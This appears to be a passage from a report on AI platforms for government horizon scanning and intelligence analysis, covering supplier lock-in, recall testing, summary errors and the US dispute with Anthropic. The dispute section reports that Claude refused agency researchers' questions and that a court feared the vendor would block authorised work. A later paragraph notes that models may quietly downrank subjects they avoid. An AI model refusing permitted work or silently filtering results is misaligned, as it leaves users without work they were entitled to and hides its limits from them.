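Both kinds of firm value reputation. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that work for intelligence agencies reassures customers in finance and healthcare, attracts talented staff and gives companies access to exceptional data for training their models. The article names no contract that grants that access, and GAMECHANGER suggests otherwise, since Booz Allen developed it on policies that were already public while the authoritative copies stayed on government networks.

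Records of what people search for may be more sensitive than the documents. GAMECHANGER's developers added software that records how long people use the tool and what for, to help improve it. A similar log from a foresight team would show which ports, companies or diseases a ministry was worried about, so a contract needs to specify who can read it.

### Claims measured by the seller

Suppliers publish most of the evidence that their platforms save time. Faculty says that its work for Dstl has saved "hundreds of analyst hours" but doesn't say over what period, for how many people or how anyone measured it. For a team of ten analysts who each work 1,600 hours a year, saving 200 hours in a year would be about 1% of their time, and saving 900 would be about 6%. Adarga claims in a press release that Defence Support saves significant time and produces better insights, but gives no figures. Customers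 also praise the products, as Dstl does on Faculty's website, but an office that has chosen and paid for a tool has reasons to say that it works.

Time-saving estimates can also look more exact than they are. A member of the GAMECHANGER team told Brookings that a policy typically needs seven hours of review, often by more than 50 organisations, and put the total at about 1,400 hours. Seven hours for each of 50 organisations is only 350, so the total assumes about four reviewers in each, which the published quotation doesn't mention. The department circulates about 12 policies a month, which gives 16,800 hours a month of "opportunity to save". That total covers all the time spent on reviewing, including the reading and arguing that a search engine can't do. Another user's estimate, that a three-hour check of one policy's references now takes about ten minutes, is easier to believe because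 it describes a single task, though it is still a guess.

GAMECHANGER returns fewer documents per search than it used to, while the number that people open has stayed fairly steady. Brookings takes this as a sign that the results have become more accurate. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if the search had started to drop useful documents along with useless ones, because people can't open documents that the search doesn't return. A buyer could check by adding known useful documents to the collection and counting how many the search finds.

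### Changing models, closed models and lock-in

A customer who uses a model on the supplier's computers usually can't stop the supplier from changing it. This is a problem for foresight teams, which often compare one year's scan with the next. If a model marks 2% of 300,000 articles as worth reading (6,000) and its successor marks 3% (9,000), a chart of signals per month would jump by half even if nothing in the world had changed. A team can guard against this by running the same set of articles through every new version. Dstl hasn't named the model that scores its articles, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed.

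Firms also limit what customers can inspect. Just Security argues that intelligence staff need to know a model's training data, biases and typical failures before they rely on it, while companies want to protect the same details as trade secrets. Open code, like GAMECHANGER's, solves only part of this problem, because reading an LLM platform's code wouldn't explain why its model rated one article above another.

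Lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, builds up through ordinary decisions. Tame wanted GAMECHANGER to work with the data in Advana, which Booz Allen already ran with the department, so the company was the natural partner. The open code lets other agencies copy the tool, but after the original government team left, the contractor probably held much of the practical knowledge. Low prices can also lead to lock-in. In 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, and Google discussed comparable terms, according to PYMNTS. By the end of a year, staff have built their prompts and habits around one product.

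Question-answering systems also have technical lock-in, because comparing a question's embedding with the stored ones works only if the same model produced both. A team that changes its embedding model must reprocess the whole collection and repeat its accuracy tests.

### The dispute between Washington and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fell out publicly with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers and the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, on classified US networks. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude was the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. The company listed intelligence analysis among Claude's uses. If that is right, the department had only one supplier of frontier models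 for its classified work when the dispute began.

Anthropic and the defence department disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered this a violation of their rights. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic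 products removed within 180 days, or by 2 September.

The order covered searching foreign journals for early signs of change, although this involves neither of the uses that Anthropic had barred. Analysts who used Claude to summarise technical papers therefore had to find another tool. By 1 May the department had agreed terms with eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, for AI on classified systems. It is unknown how well the replacements did the same work, and the Congressional Research Service lists the cost and difficulty of switching models among the issues Congress might ask about.

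Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California suspended one designation and Trump's directive on 26 March. On 27 August the judge permanently struck down that designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

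The Washington ruling matters for research tools because part of the government's evidence was about research. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

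Any supplier's model has limits on what it will do, and users may discover a limit only when they run into it. A refusal to answer is visible, but in triage, a model that avoided a subject could give low scores to articles about it, and an analyst would see a shorter list with no warning.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Meanwhile the Defense Department can keep removing Claude, but the ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using it. Politico reported in April that agencies were sidestepping the president's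 ban to test Anthropic's Mythos model, though Reuters couldn't confirm the report (*Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, 2026). The Californian judge had suspended the ban by then.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can also cut off other governments' access to AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, as Lawfare explained. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored the models.

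The episode alarmed American allies, although few teams can have come to depend on a model that was three days old and none of these accounts names a foresight office that lost a tool. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it something that can happen with "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that Washington had made Anthropic do to allied governments what a US memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States. A national security directive from the same month told American agencies to diversify their suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov. Allied governments can also diversify, but this helps them less if all their suppliers are American.

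Something similar happened with the next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, even though Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licences. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

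The administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in early August and declined to publish it. Writing in Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) said it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A British or Canadian team therefore can't be sure of getting the next American model at the same time as American agencies.

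A domestic supplier offers some protection. Baxter links the growing importance of British suppliers such as Adarga partly to uncertainty about relations with the United States. But a British platform can contain American models, and Baxter doesn't say who trained the 35 or more models in Adarga's platform. RAND builds its air-gapped systems on open-source models. Nobody outside can withdraw or alter a model that runs on a team's own machines, and the team can keep one version for as long as it needs comparable results. But the team has to maintain the system itself, which GAMECHANGER's government staff found very difficult, and it can upgrade only when somebody releases a better open model.

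## Do the platforms find what matters, and what do they miss?

Published tests suggest that AI sorting saves a lot of reading when a team can describe what it wants, and much less when the useful documents are vague or concern the distant future. None of these tests took place inside a defence or intelligence agency. No such agency appears to have published how many useful documents its platform misses, and the one hit rate that a defence laboratory has released isn't enough to work this out.

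### Why a hit rate says nothing about misses

Dstl's Discovery pipeline triages over 300,000 articles a month with a hit rate of up to 40%, but the Government Analysis Function doesn't say how many articles the analysts now read. If they read 800 a month, for example, a 40% hit rate would give them 320 useful ones.

Whether 320 is a good result depends on how many useful articles the stream contained. If 1% of the 300,000 were useful, there were 3,000, and the team found about 11% of them. If 0.2% were useful, there were 600, and it found about 53%. Both base rates are assumptions, like the 800. In general, if analysts read *n* articles from a stream of *N*, with hit rate *h* and base rate *b*, then

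recall = *nh* / (*Nb*).

The hit rate is 40% in both cases, but the team misses about nine in ten useful articles in one case and about half in the other.

Under the old way of working, analysts found about 1% of their articles useful, which gives a rough clue to the real base rate. If they had picked articles at random, about 1% of the whole stream would be useful. They presumably picked ones that looked promising, which suggests that the true share is lower and recall better than 11%. But the pipeline may collect from richer sources than they used, which would raise the share. Reading time also limits recall. With 3,000 useful articles a month, analysts who read 800 would miss at least 2,200, even if every article they read were useful.

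People who search tend not to notice what they have missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test on about 40,000 documents collected for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed their searches were finding about 75% of the relevant evidence, but they were finding about 20%. The keyword system they used is outdated, but users of modern platforms also see only what the software returns.

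### Health scans: SCANAR and AIDOC

To measure recall, somebody has to judge the relevance of every item in the collection. The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University, a civilian centre that looks for new medicines and medical devices, had done that for a dozen past scans. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* describes how the centre used those scans to test two of its own tools.

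SCANAR collects news by running an analyst's list of queries on Google News. It keeps up to 100 results per query, removes duplicates, and ranks the articles first by how high Google placed them and then by how many queries returned them.

AIDOC sorts documents of any kind. An analyst marks a few as useful, and the software turns every document into an embedding and ranks the documents by their similarity to the marked ones. The analyst reads the top of the list, marks more, and the software sorts again. In a more elaborate version, an LLM also gives each document a yes (1) or a no (0), and AIDOC adds that to a similarity score between 0 and 1. Documents with a yes therefore generally rank above those with a no, regardless of similarity.

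The Newcastle team replayed its twelve scans and four public collections of toxicology papers 15 times each, with the analysts' old decisions as the answer key. Its main measure is "work saved over sampling at 95% recall". If *U* is the number of documents still unread when the analyst has found 95% of the useful ones, and *N* is the size of the collection, then

work saved = *U*/*N* − 0.05.

The formula subtracts 5% because someone reading in random order would, on average, reach 95% recall with 5% of the collection unread. An analyst who reaches 95% recall after reading 300 of 1,000 documents scores 70% − 5% = 65%. The team also reports the true negative rate, the share of useless documents that nobody had to open, which is usually higher.

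The team puts the saving at about 65% with an LLM and 62% without one. Its averages over all 16 collections are lower. The LLM version saved 50% of the work and had a true negative rate of 60%, compared with 42% and 51% for AIDOC's simplest version. The 65% and 62% figures are probably true negative rates calculated without the least suitable data. Results varied widely between collections.

| Collection | Share useful | Work saved, similarity only | Work saved, with LLM |
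|---|---|---|---|
| Funding calls on women's health | 0.7% | 56% | 86% |
| Trial records on AI technologies | 8% | 56% | 76% |
| News on health screening | 22% | 35% | 49% |
| News on quantum technology | 20% | 0.3% | 29% |
| Trial records on rare and repurposed medicines | 12% | 7% | 3% |

On the rare-medicine records, AIDOC did no better than random order. The records alone didn't contain enough information, and the analysts had needed outside sources on rare diseases to make their decisions. The LLM didn't always help either. On journal articles about ways to deliver treatments, it reduced the work saved by 13 percentage points.

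The quantum news matters most for foresight. Many of those articles described technology that might one day help medicine but that nobody had yet used there. When the team removed such vague and distant items from the answer key, the number of articles counted as useful fell from 254 to 168, and the work saved rose from 29% to 50%. The removed items had caused most of the errors. This is only one collection, labelled by one analyst, but vague articles about distant possibilities are very close to what foresight teams call weak signals.

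Even the savings in the table assume that the analyst knows when recall has reached 95%, which nobody can tell in the middle of a real scan. The team therefore tried a statistical rule that estimates from the results so far whether it is safe to stop. At its standard setting, the rule met the 95% target and saved 20% of the reading. Less cautious settings saved 27% or 32%, but a few runs stopped at 93% or 94% recall. A 20% saving is useful for a scan of 1,000 news articles, but with 300,000 a month it would still leave 240,000 to read. A team like Dstl's therefore can't aim for 95% recall and has to accept that it will miss more.

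### BackTrend: can AI systems name the weak signals of the past?

Weak signals are also difficult to test because it may take years to learn which signs mattered. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by working backwards. It starts with 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024, taken from a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and looks for the small research directions that preceded them.

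They collected about 278,000 papers on these topics from 2019 to 2024 and had an LLM extract up to two research problems or methods from each abstract published up to 2023. Merging near-duplicates left 133,426 candidates. They then calculated each candidate's yearly frequency by dividing the number of papers on it by the number of papers on its parent topic. They kept a candidate only if its frequency started low, grew roughly exponentially, was still growing near the end of 2023 and reached at least 1.2 times its earlier peak in 2024. For 2024, they counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because research directions often change names as they grow.

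Only 125 candidates passed. Two of the researchers checked each one and kept 66 weak signals, which belong to 18 of the 25 topics. One of these signals is the combination of language models with document retrieval, now known as RAG. Its frequency was 3% of its 2023 level in 2019, 17% in 2020, 25% in 2021 and 45% in 2022. In 2024 it was almost three times the 2023 level.

Zhou and colleagues then tested seven systems: three large LLMs without search (GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-R1), two smaller models with RAG and two research agents. Each system received a topic's name and had to list at least ten early signals from 2019 to 2023, using only evidence from before 2024. The score was F1, which combines precision *P* (here, the share of guesses that match a real signal) and recall *R*:

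F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A system that makes ten guesses and finds one of two signals has a precision of 10%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 17%. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 10.1%, and its ten most confident guesses covered 18.5% of the signals. The other systems had F1 scores of 4.4% to 6.6%, and their ten most confident guesses covered 8.4% to 14.4%. Another LLM marked the guesses, and human markers gave similar scores, with 9.0% for the best system.

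Most wrong guesses were close to the subject. For "trustworthy AI", the real signals included how to measure people's trust in AI and how to keep that trust at the right level, but GPT-5.4 named technical problems, such as models failing on unfamiliar data. Zhou and colleagues call this topic drift. Other guesses were too narrow, shared words with a signal but meant something else, or covered only part of the answer. For "machine unlearning", which means making a model forget particular data, GPT-5.4 ranked the signal about data spread over many devices ninth and missed the one about networks.

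More searching helped only up to a point. One agent covered 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of search and 10.4% with no limit on searching. On the seven topics without any validated signal, every system still listed guesses, about six on average. This matters to a foresight team as much as the missed signals do, because a platform that always returns something can make a quiet month look eventful.

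The F1 scores understate how well the systems did. Most lists had only one or two correct answers, so even a system that found every signal in its ten guesses would have averaged about 33%. The marking was also strict. Two people reviewed 100 guesses marked wrong, and one judged 57% of them to be plausible weak signals and the other 49%. Coverage isn't lowered by short answer lists, but by that measure the best system still missed four signals in five.

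The test was also easier than real foresight because the systems were given the name of the topic that would matter, which a foresight team doesn't know. The LLMs without search had probably also been trained on text about 2024, and the researchers could only ask them to ignore it. All 25 topics come from AI research, which is unusually well documented online, so the results may not carry over to shipping or public health. The systems tested are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, but they have been trained on even more text about how these topics turned out, so a fair repeat would need more recent signals.

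### Do research agents search better?

While the agents in BackTrend had to name signals, other laboratory tests check the earlier step of finding the right documents, with mixed results. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a "deep research" system that read a paper in full and followed its references found roughly ten times the share of the relevant literature that a plain keyword search found. The comparison is weak, though, because the keyword search missed most of that literature.

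In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers. These figures may somewhat understate how well the agents search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that researchers regularly cite papers that have little to do with their topic, so their reference lists are an imperfect standard.

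The test closest to foresight is *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find papers that later inspired new research. Ordinary search software placed 70% of the right papers in its top 100. The agents found almost none of the remaining 30%, and they ranked only 57% or 48% of those in the top 100 highly, depending on the agent. As a result, roughly 40% or 34% of all the right papers ended up where a reader would see them. An agent could in theory follow links into distant subjects, but these agents' follow-up searches tended to narrow to a subtopic and miss papers elsewhere.

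*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can cite every source accurately and still rest on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from an agent's report that its sample is unrepresentative.

### Funding proposals and risky preprints

Two further civilian studies from 2026 test tasks that foresight teams would recognise. In the first, *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals*, Ruan, Salatino and colleagues used the titles and abstracts of 42 publicly funded UK research projects. They hope eventually to spot emerging fields in about 350,000 applications. Mistral, an LLM, picked out the key terms in each proposal, and existing government-backed software used them to choose a topic from a standard list. It chose the right topic for 38 of the 42 proposals. When the software picked out the terms itself,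 it got 30 right, partly because it had extracted words such as "however" and "thousands".

The study tested only 42 proposals, so the better method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 96%. Both LLMs in the study also invented terms that weren't in the text, about 1.6 per proposal for Mistral and 2.8 for GPT-4o, although a simple program can catch these by searching the original for each term. More importantly for foresight, the test measures whether a method assigns proposals to existing topics. Ruan and colleagues note that fixed vocabularies struggle with new terminology. A proposal in a truly new field has no correct topic on the list, so a score of 38 out of 42 is weak evidence of an ability to find such fields.

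The second study, *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), looked for biology papers whose findings someone might misuse. It collected 52,713 papers posted on the bioRxiv server before peer review, and a keyword filter kept 2,361 (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 of these three times each on 17 criteria, from 0 to 5, and flagged 232 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the criteria. Only eight of the 17 reached 0.67, the level researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. No large group of experts checked the flags.

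Unusually, Sharma and colleagues also checked a random 500 of the papers their filter had rejected. These scored an average of 0.02 out of 5, which they took as a sign that the filter worked. This is encouraging, but some of those papers could still have deserved a flag. Over 500 papers and 17 criteria, the average adds up to 170 points, and a single score of 3 is enough for a flag, so in principle the filter could have wrongly rejected as many as 56 of the 500.

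Even if none of the 500 sampled papers were useful, the process could still have missed a fair number. When a random sample contains no useful documents, the highest plausible share in the whole set is about three divided by the sample size, here 0.6%. That is about 300 of the roughly 50,000 rejected papers. If the model flagged papers at the same rate across everything that passed the filter, it would flag about 550. The whole process could therefore have a recall of about 65% even if the sample contained no useful papers.

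### Why sorting by similarity may work against novelty

A tool like AIDOC learns from the documents that analysts have marked as useful. If a team's past finds are all about submarines and sonar, the cod paper starts near the bottom of the list, so nobody opens or marks it. The next round of sorting then learns from more submarine papers and leaves it there. Any platform that recommends articles based on what an analyst has read, as part of Dstl's does, can create the same loop.

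Similarity scores are also crude, and can miss the small differences in wording that separate a new idea from an old one. When Zhou and colleagues tried an automatic similarity measure on the BackTrend guesses, all seven systems scored between 80% and 88%, because almost any two phrases about AI share vocabulary. The measure rated a guess about interpreting models as closer to the real signal, "long-context understanding", than the correct guess.

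Keyword searches can also miss work that doesn't use a field's usual terms. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of research on specialised AI models, reports that its own search missed about one in seven papers already known to be relevant. Most of the missed papers didn't use the usual terms, and some were among the field's founding papers. A broader version of the search returned about 865,000 records, far too many to read. New ideas often appear before their vocabulary has settled, so a foresight team's keyword searches are likely to miss some of them for the same reason.

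Analysts also pass their habits on to the software. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that organisations can overlook weak signals that conflict with their assumptions. If analysts skip such documents, the software learns to skip them too. Asking an LLM for ideas may not help much. In April 2024, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot for weak signals of disease outbreaks and got standard answers, such as more fever cases in emergency departments (*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, 2025). A follow-up question about how a disease spreads after the first outbreak produced nearly the same answer. Current models are much better, but they still generate common answers more easily than unusual ones.

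None of this directly measures how many new ideas similarity sorting misses. In most of the Newcastle collections, it still clearly beat random order. On the quantum news, the largest gain came from adding the LLM, which answered yes or no based on a written description of what the team wanted, not on past finds. A team worried about missing new ideas could therefore rely less on similarity and still sort automatically.

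### Checking what the software rejected

The direct way to look for misses is to read a random sample of the rejected documents. Lawyers who use software to search for evidence call this an elusion test, and ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains how it works. The rarer the useful documents are, the more reading the test takes. In the illustrative Dstl figures, about 299,200 articles a month go unread. If 1% of the stream is useful, 2,680 of the unread articles are useful, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine of them. If 0.2% is useful, only 280 of the unread articles are, and the sample would contain about one.

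A sample of that size could therefore help distinguish a recall of 11% from one of 53%, but it would not measure either precisely. If recall were 53%, there would be a 39% chance that the sample contained no useful articles. At five minutes an article, the check would take about 83 hours. A team might do that once or twice a year but is unlikely to do it every month.

Sampling only the documents the platform rejected can also make recall look too high, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, which recommends also sampling the documents people have already reviewed. An analyst may have opened a useful article and dismissed it, and a sample of unopened articles would miss that mistake.

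More exact guarantees require reading many more documents. For a target of 90% recall, one method in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) needs a random sample that contains 49 useful documents. If 1% of documents are useful, that means reading about 4,900. If only 0.2% are, it means reading about 24,500, which would take two and a half years at 800 a month.

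Some researchers propose dropping the recall target. The rules in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weigh the effort of reading more against the value of what it might turn up, and can justify stopping while useful documents remain unread. The methods in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) end the reading once the documents contain enough information to settle the question. On reviews of medical tests, this cut the reading substantially and usually led to the same conclusion as reading everything. Both approaches suit questions that have an answer. In foresight, the next document may add nothing or may change the whole assessment, and its value is hard to estimate beforehand.

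Reading a random sample of rejected articles can help estimate how many signals a platform misses, but it is a poor way to find them. If 100 of the 800 articles analysts read each month were random rejects, they would lose about 40 finds at a 40% hit rate and gain about one at a 1% base rate. They would do better to read 100 articles picked by a different method, such as Dstl's search for weakly linked papers, and compare what each method finds that the other misses.

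Some precautions take almost no effort. SCANAR keeps every article it retrieves, including those nobody chose, so a team that learns it missed something can check whether the article was in the collection. The Newcastle team also recommends plotting useful documents found against documents read. If the line crosses the diagonal that random reading would produce, the sorting isn't working, and the analysts should read everything. If it stays close to the diagonal without crossing it, they should weigh the risk of missing something against the time they have.

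## How often are the summaries and answers wrong?

Published error rates for AI summaries and answers range from 4% to over 70%, largely because the tests measure different things. The rates come from civilian or laboratory tests, and no defence or intelligence agency appears to have published one for the text its own platform generates. The two failures in official use with the fullest public record happened in a British police force and an Australian welfare department.

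### Four kinds of error

Suppose page 9 of the invented cod paper contains this paragraph, here in English:

On three calm nights in March the cable also registered small boats within 200 metres, their engines barely running. It registered none in stronger winds. A Danish group with a similar cable in shallower water detected no boats on any night.

An analyst asks a platform what the paper shows about detecting boats. Each of these answers is faulty in a different way.

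| Fault | The platform's answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | The team also tracked a submarine in April (Hansen, 2024). | The paper mentions no submarine, and Hansen's paper doesn't exist. |
| Real citation that doesn't support the claim | The cable can tell one type of boat from another (cod paper, page 9). | Page 9 exists but has nothing about types of boat. |
| Overstatement | Disused seabed cables detect small boats at night. | The three nights, the calm weather and the distance are missing. |
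| Hidden disagreement | The cable registered small boats within 200 metres on three calm nights (cod paper, page 9). | The sentence is true and the citation is right, but the Danish result is missing. |

Invented citations are easy to catch because nobody can find the paper. Overstatements are harder to spot because the paper is real and about the right subject. If a summary leaves out disagreement among its sources, even checking each sentence against its source won't reveal the problem, because every sentence matches.

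Testers draw the line around "hallucination" in different places, so two figures with that name may not be comparable.

### Guessing at unknown facts

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it didn't get right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

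These are shares of the questions that a model failed, not of all its answers. If *k* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and *g* is its guessing rate, then

share of all questions answered wrongly = *g*(1 − *k*).

Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, so it gets about 6% of all questions wrong. A second model that knows 40% and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gets about 7% wrong. The 90% and 40% are made up, but they show that a model can guess wrong five times as often when it doesn't know the answer and still make slightly fewer mistakes overall.

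The rates are an even poorer guide to document work. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, whereas a document platform gives the model the relevant passages. A model can report page 9 correctly even if it has never come across Norwegian cod research. It can also misread a passage or drop a caveat even if it never guesses, and the test wouldn't detect that.

The guessing rate matters most when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that tends to guess may then answer from memory in the same confident prose it uses elsewhere. Something similar happened in the BackTrend test of weak signals, where every system listed guesses even for topics with no validated signal.

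### Answers about the news

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public-service broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test that is closer to an analyst's work because it looked at whole answers and their sources. Journalists from 22 public-service broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it separated opinion from fact.

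Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some issue. (The EBU's summary, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, mentions more than 3,000 answers, so the percentages may cover only part of the material.) Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, including some of the same answers.

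Gemini accounts for much of this. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers and significant sourcing issues in 72%, while each of the other three assistants was below 25% on sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for any significant issue and 17% for sourcing. A year later, Google's newest models had the lowest guessing rates of the four that Artificial Analysis compared. The two tests measure different things, but buyers can't assume that a ranking from one test or year will hold in the next.

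The 45% figure is per answer, and a foresight briefing is much longer than a chatbot's reply. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one error in *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a typical answer made ten claims and 45% of answers had at least one error, about 6% of claims would be wrong. A briefing with 50 claims would then have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The figure of ten claims is only illustrative, and some issues, such as missing context, apply to a whole answer rather than a single claim.

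The sourcing figure covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, which need different remedies. A government platform can be designed to attach a source to every paragraph, which would fix missing attributions but not misleading ones. In a companion guide, the EBU and BBC list invented sources and links separately from inaccurate claims about real sources, but the headline figure doesn't separate them.

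Broadcasters have a stake in the result, because the assistants compete with them for readers and reuse their work. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act on the findings, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The assistants tested were free consumer versions from 2025 that searched the open web, not a curated collection. This was the second round, after a BBC study published in February 2025, and the results had improved somewhat since the first. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly.

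### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether LLMs overstate scientific findings when summarising them. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts and looked for changes that made a finding broader. For example, a summary might turn a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general, or a description of what happened into advice.

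Most of the models overgeneralised the findings. The worst three, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Chatbots told to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. An analyst who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore get a worse summary and trust it more.

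Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. Live Science reported that the chatbots were five times more likely to oversimplify, and Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* put it at nearly five times for some of them. The underlying figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, less than three times the human share. The 20% is an assumption, and if the human share were smaller, the ratio of percentages would be closer to 4.85.

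The models overstated findings even though they were given the source text. Most of the sources were in medicine and other sciences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates won't apply to a defence platform today. Overstatement still matters for foresight, because what is known about a weak signal often consists mainly of caveats. A summary of the cod paper that left out the three nights and the calm weather would appear to describe a working surveillance system. Agents that draft from their own condensed notes can lose such details at several stages.

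### The football match that never happened

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police in England included an invented football match in an assessment of the risk from visiting supporters. The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The police advised the city's safety advisory group, which makes recommendations about public events. On 16 October the group recommended that Maccabi's supporters get no tickets, which caused a national row.

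The error began on 5 September, when the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, for the date of Maccabi's last match in the UK. A football officer also ran a Google search. The manager's results were emailed that day to the officer in charge of the tactical plan, who noted them in the plan. The manager briefed senior commanders on them on 17 September, and they were included in a document for the safety advisory group dated 23 October. Craig Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, gave this account in a letter to MPs, but he didn't give Copilot's answer or say whether it came with a source.

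According to the document, Maccabi had played West Ham in London on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December 2025 that the two clubs had never met and that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date given (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Somebody may have noticed the error before him, but neither the police nor the advisory group had corrected the document in time.

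The invented match also obscured a real one, at Chelsea, which Mann said was Maccabi's last visit. He said that 3,000 supporters had travelled with the team and that he had been there. London's police would have had a report on that match. Mann expected that a proper assessment would have included asking them about the supposed West Ham match, which would have exposed the error within minutes.

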